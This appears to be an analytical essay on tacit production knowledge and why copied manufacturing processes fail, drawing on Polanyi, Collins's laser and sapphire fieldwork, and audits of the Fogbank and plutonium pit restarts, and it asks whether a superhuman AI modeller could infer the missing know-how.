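# Tacit production knowledge and the copying of proven manufacturing processes

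## What production know-how is and how a copied process can fail

Production know-how is the knowledge that a factory's staff use to make a product reliably and at a tolerable cost. Some of it is recorded in drawings, manuals and machine settings. The rest is in what people do each day, and a firm tends to notice it only when it tries to make the same product somewhere else. Engineers use the term technology transfer for getting a production process that works at one site or firm to work at another. The World Health Organization's guidance for medicine makers, WHO (2011), lists extra capacity, relocation and mergers among the usual motives (WHO (2022) is a newer version). Transfers often bring delays and costs far above plan, and Steenhuis and de Bruijn studied four cases in the aircraft industry to find out why.

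An imaginary plant makes ceramic insulators for spark plugs. Workers mix alumina powder with a binder, press the mix into blanks, fire the blanks in a kiln, glaze them, fire them again and test them. Each step has a recipe, which is its written settings and sequence, such as the amount of binder or the firing time and temperature. Of every 100 insulators started, 95 pass the final test, so the yield is 95%. The owner builds a second plant abroad, buys the same presses and kilns, and sends over the recipes and drawings. The old plant is the donor site and the new one is the receiving site. The receiving site's yield is 40% in its first week and 94% eight months later, at the volume the owner planned. This climb is the ramp, and a lot of money depends on how long it takes. *An Exploratory Study of International Product Transfer and Production Ramp-Up*, a case study from the hard disk industry,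 describes high-tech firms shifting their attention from how soon they launch a product to how soon they can make it in volume.

The second plant had the recipes and the machines from the first day, so the eight months need explaining. The technology writer Dan Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, attributes the difference to process knowledge, which he treats as a third form of technology alongside tools and written instructions. He argues that a novice with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe will still make a disappointing dinner. His examples from chipmaking include how to store wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are built) and how to enter a clean room. Somebody could write these things down, but nobody writes down all of them, and a newcomer with a thick enough manual can't tell which pages matter.

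### Knowing more than one can tell

The standard name for the unwritten part of production know-how is tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) contains the fuller argument. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually has no idea, or the wrong idea, how she does it. Polanyi explains that she relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride. She knows these acts only through their combined effect, and turning her full attention to them disrupts her riding.

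Polanyi granted that filming the cyclist and writing down the movements would identify some pieces of the skill and might help in training. But a learner who has practised every piece must still find the knack of putting them together. A similar difficulty arises whenever one person teaches another by instruction or by pointing at examples, because the pupil has to work out what the teacher means. A pupil who manages it has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". This fairly describes what the staff of the second insulator plant were doing for eight months.

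Polanyi thought tacit knowledge mattered in industry as well as in cycling and crafts. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, notes that he held several patents and had worked on industrial problems in Berlin, and collects his writing about machines. Polanyi held that even cloth-making and steelmaking need a measure of "unspecifiable know-how" for the work to be efficient and the product good. He also distinguished the rule by which a machine succeeds, which he called its operational principle, from the physics and chemistry of its parts. A complete physical description would not tell anyone what the machine was for, yet only physics and chemistry can explain why it breaks down. The recipe for a copied process is also a rule for success, so the people following it cannot learn from it why their blanks are cracking.

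### Collins's five kinds, on a factory floor

Polanyi's account is too broad to help an engineer with a bad yield. The sociologist Harry Collins offered a more usable one after watching physicists struggle to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or words. He divides it into five kinds. He had laboratories in mind. The factory examples below are invented, and all are set in the insulator plant.

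The first kind is *concealed* knowledge. The kiln foreman knows that the first load after a shutdown always cracks, so he runs a load of scrap through before the good blanks. He hasn't told the visitors, perhaps because the form had no space for it or because he expects the new plant to take his job. Collins finds this category philosophically dull, but it could well be the most expensive one in a factory.

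The other kinds arise even when everyone is candid and documents can be any length. With *mismatched salience*, the two sides attend to different variables. At the donor site, the mixed powder stands overnight before pressing, which everyone there considers too obvious to mention. The receiving site runs three shifts and presses the powder at once. Its engineers expect trouble with kiln temperature, so they send long emails about that and never ask about the wait. Either side would notice the difference within a day of watching the other work.

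*Ostensive* knowledge is knowledge that someone can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting another person feel the thing, but not through a description or a photograph. A glazer, for example, judges her glaze by how it runs off the paddle. The best written description she can give is "like cream", but cream varies in thickness.

*Unrecognized* knowledge is knowledge that a person has without knowing that it matters. The press operators wipe their dies with a rag that carries a trace of machine oil, which stops the blanks from sticking. A visitor who works beside them for a week will pick up the habit and take it home, and neither party will notice that any knowledge has been passed on. Now suppose the donor's press room is dry because it stands next to the kiln, and the dryness keeps the blanks sound. Nobody knows this or does anything about it, so a visitor has no habit to take home.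 Strictly, this is a fact about the building and falls outside Collins's definition, although the receiving site can't tell the two cases apart.

The last kind is *uncognized* or *uncognizable* knowledge, which people acquire through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, as children learn to form sentences. For example, an experienced shift leader who reads "kiln a bit lively" in the log knows whether to stop the line. Collins found that this kind of knowledge played no real part in the sapphire case because both groups of physicists already shared a scientific language. By the same reasoning, it should matter little in a transfer between two established ceramics firms, but a good deal when the receiving site has never made ceramics.

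Collins also describes how such difficulties fade. When people meet, they can notice things that had not been obvious to them. Better science lets people turn a habit they had not recognized into an instruction. A habit can also spread through a whole community without anyone explaining it, or someone can build a "turnkey" device that makes the skill unnecessary. A plant can therefore recover its yield without its staff being able to say what they learned.

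### Can tacit knowledge be written down?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether tacit knowledge can be made explicit. In a widely adopted account, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi treat it as explicit knowledge that has not yet been articulated. The organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas objects that they and other management writers misread Polanyi, who thought tacit knowledge essentially ineffable. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Nonaka and Georg von Krogh replied in 2009 that tacit and explicit knowledge lie on one continuum, and that embodied knowledge, at the tacit end, resists representation. Given that concession, the two sides seem to disagree less than their language suggests.

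Collins regrouped his categories in 2010, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. Relational knowledge is tacit only for contingent reasons, such as secrecy, and can become explicit at any time. Somatic knowledge lives in the body, and people can make it explicit in the sense that a machine can reproduce it. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins considers it the hard case. He thinks the physics of cycling can be fully explained, but people can't compute it fast enough to steer by it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes this and claims that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, whereas in Collins's explanation there is merely too much of it. If volume is the only obstacle, better recording and more computing power should eventually remove it. But a factory that needs good insulators doesn't need the glazer's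 skill written down, because an instrument that measured how the glaze runs could replace her judgement.

Modest versions of the claim are easier to accept. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to circumstances, so a longer manual helps experienced readers most. *The meaning of manufacturing know-how*, a survey of engineering research, describes a 1990s attempt to build software for designing press tools. The developers found it very difficult to get the know-how out of experienced people.

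### Suppliers and deliberate changes

Two other causes produce the same symptoms as missing tacit knowledge. Missing tacit knowledge is easy to blame for every bad production ramp-up because nobody can see it, which makes it hard to rule out.

A copied process can fail because the receiving site lacks the donor's suppliers. The donor site buys alumina from a firm forty kilometres away that has tuned its grinding to this customer for twenty years, and a local toolmaker re-cuts the dies within two days. The receiving site has neither, so its operators could be as skilled as the donor's and still press bad blanks because the powder is bad. Wang argues that knowledge circulates up and down a supply chain, and that the United States is weak in industrial robots and machine tools because so many of the factories that would have used them left. This is his interpretation of industrial history, and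 he does not test it, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that suppliers, rather than the donor site, hold some of the know-how behind a product.

The other cause is deliberate change, since firms rarely move a process without altering it. A firm that wants more capacity is inclined to buy a bigger kiln. A plant abroad may have a different mains supply and different rules on solvents, and its engineers may see a chance to fix something that always annoyed them. Each change may be sensible, but together they leave the receiving site running a process nobody has proven. Its staff are then doing development work, which would take time even if the donor site had passed on every habit.

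A rough way to identify why a copied process failed is to see which change restores the yield. If the yield recovers when an experienced operator from the donor site arrives, the plant lacked tacit knowledge. If it recovers with the donor's own powder, the cause was supply. If it recovers when the engineers restore the old kiln settings, their changes to the settings caused the failure. In real cases, these causes can overlap. For example, a plant may deliberately switch powders because no local firm makes the right grade, and the worker who mixes powder at the donor site might have known how to adjust for the new grade by feel.

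### Why small differences are expensive

None of this would matter much if a nearly right copy gave nearly the right yield. In a long process it doesn't. Suppose a product passes through 500 steps, as a chip might, and 99.9% of units survive each one. If losses at different steps are independent and nobody can repair a spoiled unit, the overall yield is the product of the step yields:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

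Now let the receiving site do very slightly worse, at 99.8% per step:

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the yield of every step falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the overall yield falls from 61% to 37%. If faults show up only at the final test, every unit goes through the whole line, and each good unit costs about 65% more to make. If only one step gets worse, falling from 99.9% to 90%, the overall yield drops less, to about 55%, and the engineers know which step to investigate.

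The spread-out loss is also hard to trace. By a conventional statistical standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the two plants would need about 65 finished units each to detect the difference between yields of 61% and 37%. To detect the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% at one particular step, they would need some 23,000 units each. Staff at the receiving site would know almost at once that the copy was bad, but they might run it for months before they could tell from the scrap counts where the loss occurred. Engineers can shorten the search by measuring thickness, moisture or temperature directly, but they would usually miss a cause such as an oily rag, because they can measure only the variables they have thought of.

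### The question about AI, and the evidence

A superhuman modeller is a hypothetical AI that infers and predicts physical processes better than any human team given the same data. Could it work out the missing knowledge so that the receiving site doesn't have to relearn it? Or is some of that knowledge impossible to infer from any data the AI could have, so that someone must still run the process and see what happens?

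No single kind of evidence settles this. Researchers who watch people copy one another's work can see when a missing detail surfaces. That is the best evidence on mechanism, but they have watched few sites, more of them laboratories than factories. Historical and company records cover whole industries, but many were written by participants, who often had a success to advertise or a failure to excuse and seldom noted which of the three causes was at work. Case studies of troubled transfers, such as those by Steenhuis and de Bruijn, help explain the trouble but don't show how common it is.

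Medicines regulators require measurements of a product before and after its production moves, so their files are unusually good evidence of whether a copy matched the original. Statisticians have fitted learning curves, which relate the fall in unit cost to cumulative output, to data from many plants. These curves show how much plants relearn and how quickly, but almost nothing about what they relearn. Experiments with algorithms address the question most directly, because the experimenter decides exactly what data the machine gets. However, they mostly involve processes far simpler than a factory's and machines much less capable than the hypothetical one.

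## Fieldwork on scientists copying each other's apparatus

Collins arrived at his five kinds of tacit knowledge after three decades of studying how physicists copy each other's equipment. His first case was a carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got one to run above about half an atmosphere. To make the gas lase, a current has to spread evenly through it, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians sent the current across the beam's axis, in pulses too short for an arc to form, and called the device a transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

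### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how this know-how reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He found them by asking at each one who else was trying. He interviewed the scientists, toured their laboratories, and later visited the North American groups they had learned from. Success was easy to recognize because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

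Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned a group with a working laser, or staff had moved between the two laboratories. Advice from an intermediary who knew the design only on paper did not help. Collins heard of two attempts that failed because the adviser "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

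Visits often failed too, because the hosts didn't understand their own machine. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how the later version worked. Another group supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. A second British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. The written instructions had been too demanding, and a longer manual can easily make that problem worse.

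The best-known hidden variable was the length of the lead connecting the laser's capacitor to its top electrode. Collins told Physics Today that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

A longer lead has more inductance, so it resists changes in current more strongly. The time a capacitor takes to discharge through an inductance is proportional to √(LC), where L is the inductance and C the capacitance, so quadrupling the inductance doubles the length of the pulse. A longer pulse gives an arc time to form. A circuit diagram doesn't show this effect, because it represents a lead as a plain line whatever its length.

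*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, argues that the builders of working lasers apparently didn't know about the lead. They copied a layout that happened to have a short one, so it is odd to call this knowledge, tacit or otherwise. The objection seems right to me as a point about the word, but a builder whose laser doesn't work has the same problem whichever word we use. The objection does matter for the larger question, because anyone can measure the layout of a machine without having to get the information from an expert.

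Collins looked for laboratories outside the network by writing to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching citations. These checks turned up three, four and one, respectively, of the seven laboratories he already knew about, and no new ones. If each check was as likely to find an eighth laboratory as it was to find one of the seven, and the checks were independent, the probability that all three would miss it is (4/7) × (3/7) × (6/7), or about one in five. The finding is therefore well supported for the people he met, but weaker as a claim about everyone. Collins allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

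A bigger doubt is how much the papers disclosed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done the work but never enables anyone else to do it. In 1974, Collins judged that the early articles were little more than priority claims, yet in the 2021 interview he remembered "very good information in the journals". If his earlier judgement is right, we can learn little from the failures about what honest, thorough documents could achieve. A fairer test was under way as he wrote. An American university laboratory had begun building from a newer article that gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. It first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before the attempt was finished.

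That phone call is hard to explain if none of the missing knowledge could be put into words, because the callers could only talk. Contact helped learners partly by letting them ask questions.

### Sapphire, silk and pork fat

Collins's later case concerns the measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q describes how slowly an object loses energy when it vibrates, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors, because such mirrors add less noise. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 4×10⁸ at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody in the West had measured a Q above about 5×10⁷.

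Experimenters set the crystal ringing, time the decay and calculate

Q = π × f × τ

where f is the frequency and τ is the time the amplitude takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in the study, Moscow's figure means a τ of about 53 minutes, and the best Western figure means less than seven. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which doesn't fit the formula. He may have read the Q as a number of seconds.)

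The crystal hangs in a vacuum from a loop of thread or wire around its middle, and the loop takes energy from it. Losses add up, so if the loop is the only other drain,

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(loop)

If the crystal's own Q is 4×10⁸ and the experimenter measures 5×10⁷, seven-eighths of the measured loss comes from the loop of thread. Energy escapes if the thread is a length that resonates with the crystal, if it slips in its clamp, or if it rubs against the sapphire. Grease at the point of contact reduces the rubbing, but the thread sticks and slips if there is too little, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much.

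In the summer of 1998, a team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team tried 20 suspensions over three weeks without measuring a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how he worked. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after a week of very long days, they measured a Q above 10⁸. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q didn't depend on Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

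The Glasgow team had learned several things from watching him. He used fine Chinese silk thread where they had used steel piano wire, and he greased it with lard or by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He kept the thread very short, so that its resonances were further apart and easier to avoid. On trial runs he settled for a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days after the team would have accepted the measurement.

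In Collins's account, Checkhov used the two methods interchangeably, although Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) retells the story as though the skin grease solved the mystery. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film and gave pork fat as an example. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a schematic. Two of the supposedly missing details were therefore in print, but readers had no reason to take them literally.

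### Would planned experiments have worked?

In both cases, personal contact succeeded where text had failed, but other methods might also have worked. Nobody gave a comparable laboratory better instruments and a systematic plan, then compared its progress with that of a laboratory that had visitors.

The nearest thing to such a test comes from Perth, one of the places that had struggled to match Moscow. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, hung a larger sapphire cylinder from loops of nylon, tantalum, tungsten and niobium. Fine niobium wire did best. They then varied its length, guided by a formula from Braginsky's book, and measured the Q with and without grease:

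| Wire length | Q, clean | Q, greased |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 1.0×10⁷ | 5.5×10⁷ |
| 36.5 mm | 2.0×10⁷ | 9.0×10⁷ |
| 37.5 mm | 1.0×10⁸ | 1.5×10⁸ |
| 38.0 mm | 2.9×10⁷ | 9.5×10⁷ |

Lengthening the clean wire from 36.5 to 37.5 millimetres raised the Q fivefold, and another half-millimetre lost most of the gain. An experimenter who didn't suspect the length could easily have blamed the crystal. Once the Perth group deliberately varied length and grease, they passed 10⁸ with a different wire and no silk. They already had Moscow's book and knew that a high value was possible, but their result is still good evidence that a published theory and a table of trials can replace at least some of what Glasgow learned from Checkhov.

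Theory alone would not have been enough. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, used a computer model that predicted the crystal's vibration frequencies to within 1%. The formula for losses in the suspension was much less accurate, and measured Qs had exceeded its predictions by almost a factor of ten. This was mainly because the wire picks up only part of the crystal's motion, so the team added a term for this and fitted it to their data. Each new loop of wire could also sit differently on the crystal's surface. A superhuman modeller might know immediately that length and contact mattered, but on this evidence it would still need some measurements of the contact itself.

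### How a knack becomes routine

Both hidden variables are easy to state once someone has found them. One can be stated as "Keep the lead short", and the hobbyist site Laser Kids now tells amateurs to use several terminals to keep the inductance low. This is a strong argument against treating the two cases as proof that some knowledge can't be put into words. The hard part is finding the right words. Commoncog, a website about expertise, notes that researchers often need weeks or months to make experts' knowledge explicit.

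All four of Collins's routes from knack to routine appear in these cases. The Glasgow group noticed the short thread and the quicker pumping by working alongside Checkhov. Laboratories copied short leads from one another without an explanation, until better understanding of the circuit turned the short lead into an instruction. The fourth route is the turnkey device, and Collins thought in 2001 that the sapphire measurement was becoming one.

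He was largely right. Many laboratories now balance a thin disk on a curved lens, touching it only at a point that stays still as the disk vibrates. This method, called gentle nodal suspension, needs no thread or clamp, so nobody had to write down how much lard to use. *Progress in the measurement and reduction of thermal noise in optical coatings* (2019) reports that repeated loss measurements agree within a few per cent, and that the Virgo and LIGO gravitational-wave collaborations use the system as standard. *Cryogenic Mechanical Loss of GaAs/AlGaAs Crystalline Coatings* (2026) warns that if the disk moves at the point of contact, friction there swamps the loss that the experimenter wants to measure.

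### From the laboratory to the factory

A laboratory can tolerate a lower success rate than a factory can. One of Collins's laser builders said that big TEA lasers worked perhaps one day in five. *Mechanical Characterisation of Silicon for the ETpathfinder Test Masses* (2025) reports the lowest loss measured across about three hangings of each sample. That is sensible when nearly every mistake adds loss, but a factory's yield has to include the failed insulators as well as the best one. A factory also needs its process to work in wet weather and with new operators, and neither of Collins's studies followed a copy for long enough to test that.

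The laser builders were also rivals, and some kept secrets by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A firm that owns both plants can at least order its staff to help. The closest case to a factory transfer in Collins's laser study involved two Canadian firms that bought rights to the design and received engineers' drawings and continuing advice. At least one of them was selling lasers, but because it had both the drawings and the advice, its success doesn't show whether the drawings alone would have been enough.

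Factories also have far more data. The Glasgow group completed 20 suspensions in three weeks, whereas a production line may process thousands of units in that time and log the settings for each. This favours planned experiments, although a long process has many more steps where an unnoticed detail, such as the length of a lead, could matter, and every failed trial wastes product.

Collins acknowledged that he chose cases that suited his argument. He called the TEA laser probably "untypically suitable" because the field was so new that scientists hadn't picked up its habits during their training. He did not try to count the devices that laboratories copied from a paper without trouble. His fieldwork shows that good physicists can fail for months over a detail that fits in one sentence, but not how often this happens in a laboratory or on a production line.

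## Interviews and audits on nuclear weapons production and Fogbank

The physicists in Collins's studies could visit a laboratory where the apparatus worked, but nobody can do that when a process has stopped everywhere. American weapons makers have had to restart such processes more than once since the Cold War. Auditors have published accounts of what went wrong because the work is publicly funded.

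### The claim that bombs could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that, contrary to a common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". They reasoned that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which one person has to pass to another. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training anyone, the physics and the drawings would survive, but a country that wanted a bomb again would have to partly reinvent it.

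Part of the evidence came from interviews with weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement. Their computer programs simplified the physics, so a designer had to know how far to trust a prediction. Designers learned this from older colleagues and from seeing how predictions compared with test explosions. After the United States stopped its underground tests in 1992, they could no longer check predictions against new explosions. The testimony is credible, but the designers had an interest in giving it. After the Cold War, their laboratories had to justify continued government funding, and the claim that their staff were irreplaceable was a good argument for it.

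The rest of the evidence came from the countries that followed the United States. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, listed Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and India. These later programmes were not much quicker than the first, as they should have been if explicit knowledge were enough, since they knew that a bomb was possible and could read a good deal about how the Americans had built one. The Americans needed about three years, from 1942 to 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from its all-out start in August 1945, even with the help of spies. Britain took nearly six years from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. China took almost ten years.

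These comparisons are suggestive, but they can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an incomplete list of what a country needs besides the will to build nuclear weapons: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A shortage of any of these would slow a programme down, and no later programme began with American wartime resources. All five countries that had tested by 1964 also succeeded on their first test, so reinvention, though slow, was fairly dependable, which counts against the strong form of the argument.

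Another objection is that tacit knowledge may arise in dealings between designers, machinists and suppliers, in which case a laboratory can't save it by keeping a few experienced designers on the payroll. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos proposed this "transactional" view in a 2007 paper that asked the uninvention question about the whole weapons complex. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to it.

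MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about design. The best-documented loss since then was in manufacturing.

### Fogbank, from shutdown to "Code Blue"

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American warheads. The government keeps the material's composition and purpose secret, but has said a fair amount about the trouble it had remaking it. Workers produced Fogbank in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Production ended around 1990 (accounts differ on the year), and the government later dismantled the production facility, except for a small pilot line for test quantities.

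In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on submarines. The programme needed Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that Fogbank's makers had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

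NNSA recognised early that Fogbank was among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible three-part plan. It would open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before production had to start. Meanwhile, engineers would practise on the pilot line. NNSA would also develop a substitute that was easier to make.

All three parts went wrong. The plant was Y-12's first new manufacturing building in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and then argued with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction and could only complain. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning.

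The pilot line ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. Engineers resumed work in 2004 and learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but they did less of the work than planned.

NNSA dropped the substitute at the start because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. NNSA also had better reasons for choosing Fogbank, since computer models in 2000 couldn't show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like it, and the Navy preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests.

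In March 2007, NNSA discovered that the final batches of new Fogbank had problems. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and factories. It also revived the substitute, because the models had since improved. NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year after it was due.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. Less than a third of the overrun therefore went to solving the manufacturing problem. Some retellings give a total of $92 million, which counts the $23 million twice. None of these sums includes the new plant or the years of relearning that NNSA had always intended to pay for.

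GAO blamed the delay mostly on management rather than lost knowledge, noting that the year lost in opening the plant almost exactly matched the year lost by the programme. The dates support this. The plant opened in about the spring of 2006, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA announced that it had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008. That is about two years, the time NNSA had originally set aside for relearning. The estimate was good, but meeting it took an emergency effort, and the engineers had already practised on the pilot line for several years.

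### The impurity

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", published in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, gives the technical explanation. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarizes it. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the restart team reconstructed the process from historical records. They ran it in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements, but the product didn't work properly because it was purer than the original.

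The team traced the fault to a single impurity in a feed material. The old cleaning method had left some of the impurity behind, which subtly changed the structure of the finished Fogbank. A later stage of the process relied on that change. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity, so the later stage no longer worked properly.

Nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered, so nobody documented its role, tested for it or controlled it. The original scientists had noted production failures similar to the restart team's. Perhaps the amount of impurity had varied all along, and they kept producing the material without learning why some batches failed.

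If someone had interviewed every Fogbank worker in 1989 and written down everything they believed about the process, the impurity would not have appeared in the record, except possibly as something to remove. Specifications normally set an upper limit on contamination, so an unusually clean batch of feed passes every check. The equivalent in the insulator plant would be a careful new manager giving the press operators clean rags.

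A record of what the workers did would have been more useful than a record of what they believed. With a complete account of the old cleaning method, the new plant could have copied it and got the right result without understanding why it worked. Stored samples of the old feed and product would have been better still, because chemists could have compared them with the new ones. Without such a comparison, any investigator, human or AI, would have had to run trials that varied the purity. Experienced workers might also have rebuilt the old cleaning step out of habit, in which case the plant lost a fix that the departing staff didn't know they had.

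Fogbank therefore fits poorly with the idea of tacit knowledge as a secret in an expert's head. It also involves a deliberate change of process, since the engineers cleaned the feed differently from their predecessors. The change was harmful only because of a dependence that nobody had recognized, and nobody would have discovered that dependence if the cleaning had stayed the same. Calling either the change or the unrecognized dependence the real cause would be misleading.

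The restart team ended up knowing more about the process than the original makers. The first plant had depended on an impurity that happened to be in its feed. The restart team worked out how much of the impurity the process needs, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount. Collins described this route, in which better science turns an unrecognized habit into an instruction.

### Who says the knowledge was lost?

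In questions and answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in August 2009, NNSA said that it "did not lose the recipe" and had met the difficulties expected in any new production of a complex material. It acknowledged that losing experienced staff had complicated the work. In four of its answers, it called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than" the original, with slight variations in wording.

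GAO's account is more persuasive. NNSA was defending its reputation, and its announcements about the programme had not always been reliable. In February 2009 it announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead, but in June *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) relayed a press report that the Navy had yet to receive one. NNSA's denial may still be true in a narrow sense, because it had a recipe, or at least enough records to reconstruct one, although following it produced bad Fogbank.

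Supporters of a new generation of warheads cited Fogbank as proof that the country couldn't maintain its old ones indefinitely. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written from the disarmament side, replies that the engineers solved the problem once it got enough emphasis. Each side has a point, because the loss was serious but the repair was quick compared with designing a new warhead.

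The GAO audit also describes a less famous case, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. NNSA planned to reuse an existing plastic, found in tests that it didn't work under certain conditions, and then failed to manufacture a replacement. The military relaxed the requirement, but by then NNSA no longer made the original plastic either, so it recovered the plastic from other bombs that were being retired. The programme had also assumed that computer analysis would get the design right, so its schedule allowed no time for failed tests, and some tests failed.

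### Restarting plutonium pits

Fogbank might be an unusual case. Pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, are a useful comparison because their makers left far better records. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most American pits between 1952 and 1989. Production ended after the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the site. Staff boxed up the production records and sent them to a vault, where, according to the laboratory, they were nearly forgotten.

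Los Alamos got the job of restarting pit production. It was better suited than most sites to take over the work, since it had made the first pits in 1945 and kept making a few for research. *The Pit Production Story* (Kautz, Mann and colleagues, 2003) dates the request to 1993. NNSA dates the specific task, recreating the pit of the W88 warhead, to 1996. More W88 pits were needed because inspectors destroy some to check the condition of the stockpile, and Rocky Flats hadn't made enough to allow for this.

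Los Alamos produced its first W88 pit in 2003. *U.S. Produces First Plutonium Pit Since 1989*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that this took 42 processes, which the laboratory had finished qualifying the previous December. Before the pit could go into a weapon, the laboratory still had to certify it through experiments, analysis and computer modelling. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that production had taken eight years and that the cost would reach $1.5 billion by the time of certification in 2007. Los Alamos replaced the pits in 31 warheads between 2007 and 2011, when the campaign ended.

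Forgetting explains at most part of the time the restart took, because the laboratory also had to prove a new production line without the nuclear tests its predecessors could use. That would have taken years even if every Rocky Flats worker had moved to New Mexico. Statistics from ordinary factories are a better guide to how quickly experience fades. But the case does show that good records, existing expertise and a generous budget don't make a restart quick when the standard of proof is high.

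The second restart is still under way. On 1 October 2024, thirteen years after the W88 campaign ended, NNSA put its diamond stamp, the mark of acceptance, on what it calls the first production unit. In June 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory still described this as a major milestone. One accepted pit shows that the process can meet the standard, but not the production yield or how fast the line can run. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Nuclear Weapons Council Commemorates Pit Production Milestone At Los Alamos National Laboratory* quotes a manager who said after the first unit that attention was moving to construction.

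### Saving what is left

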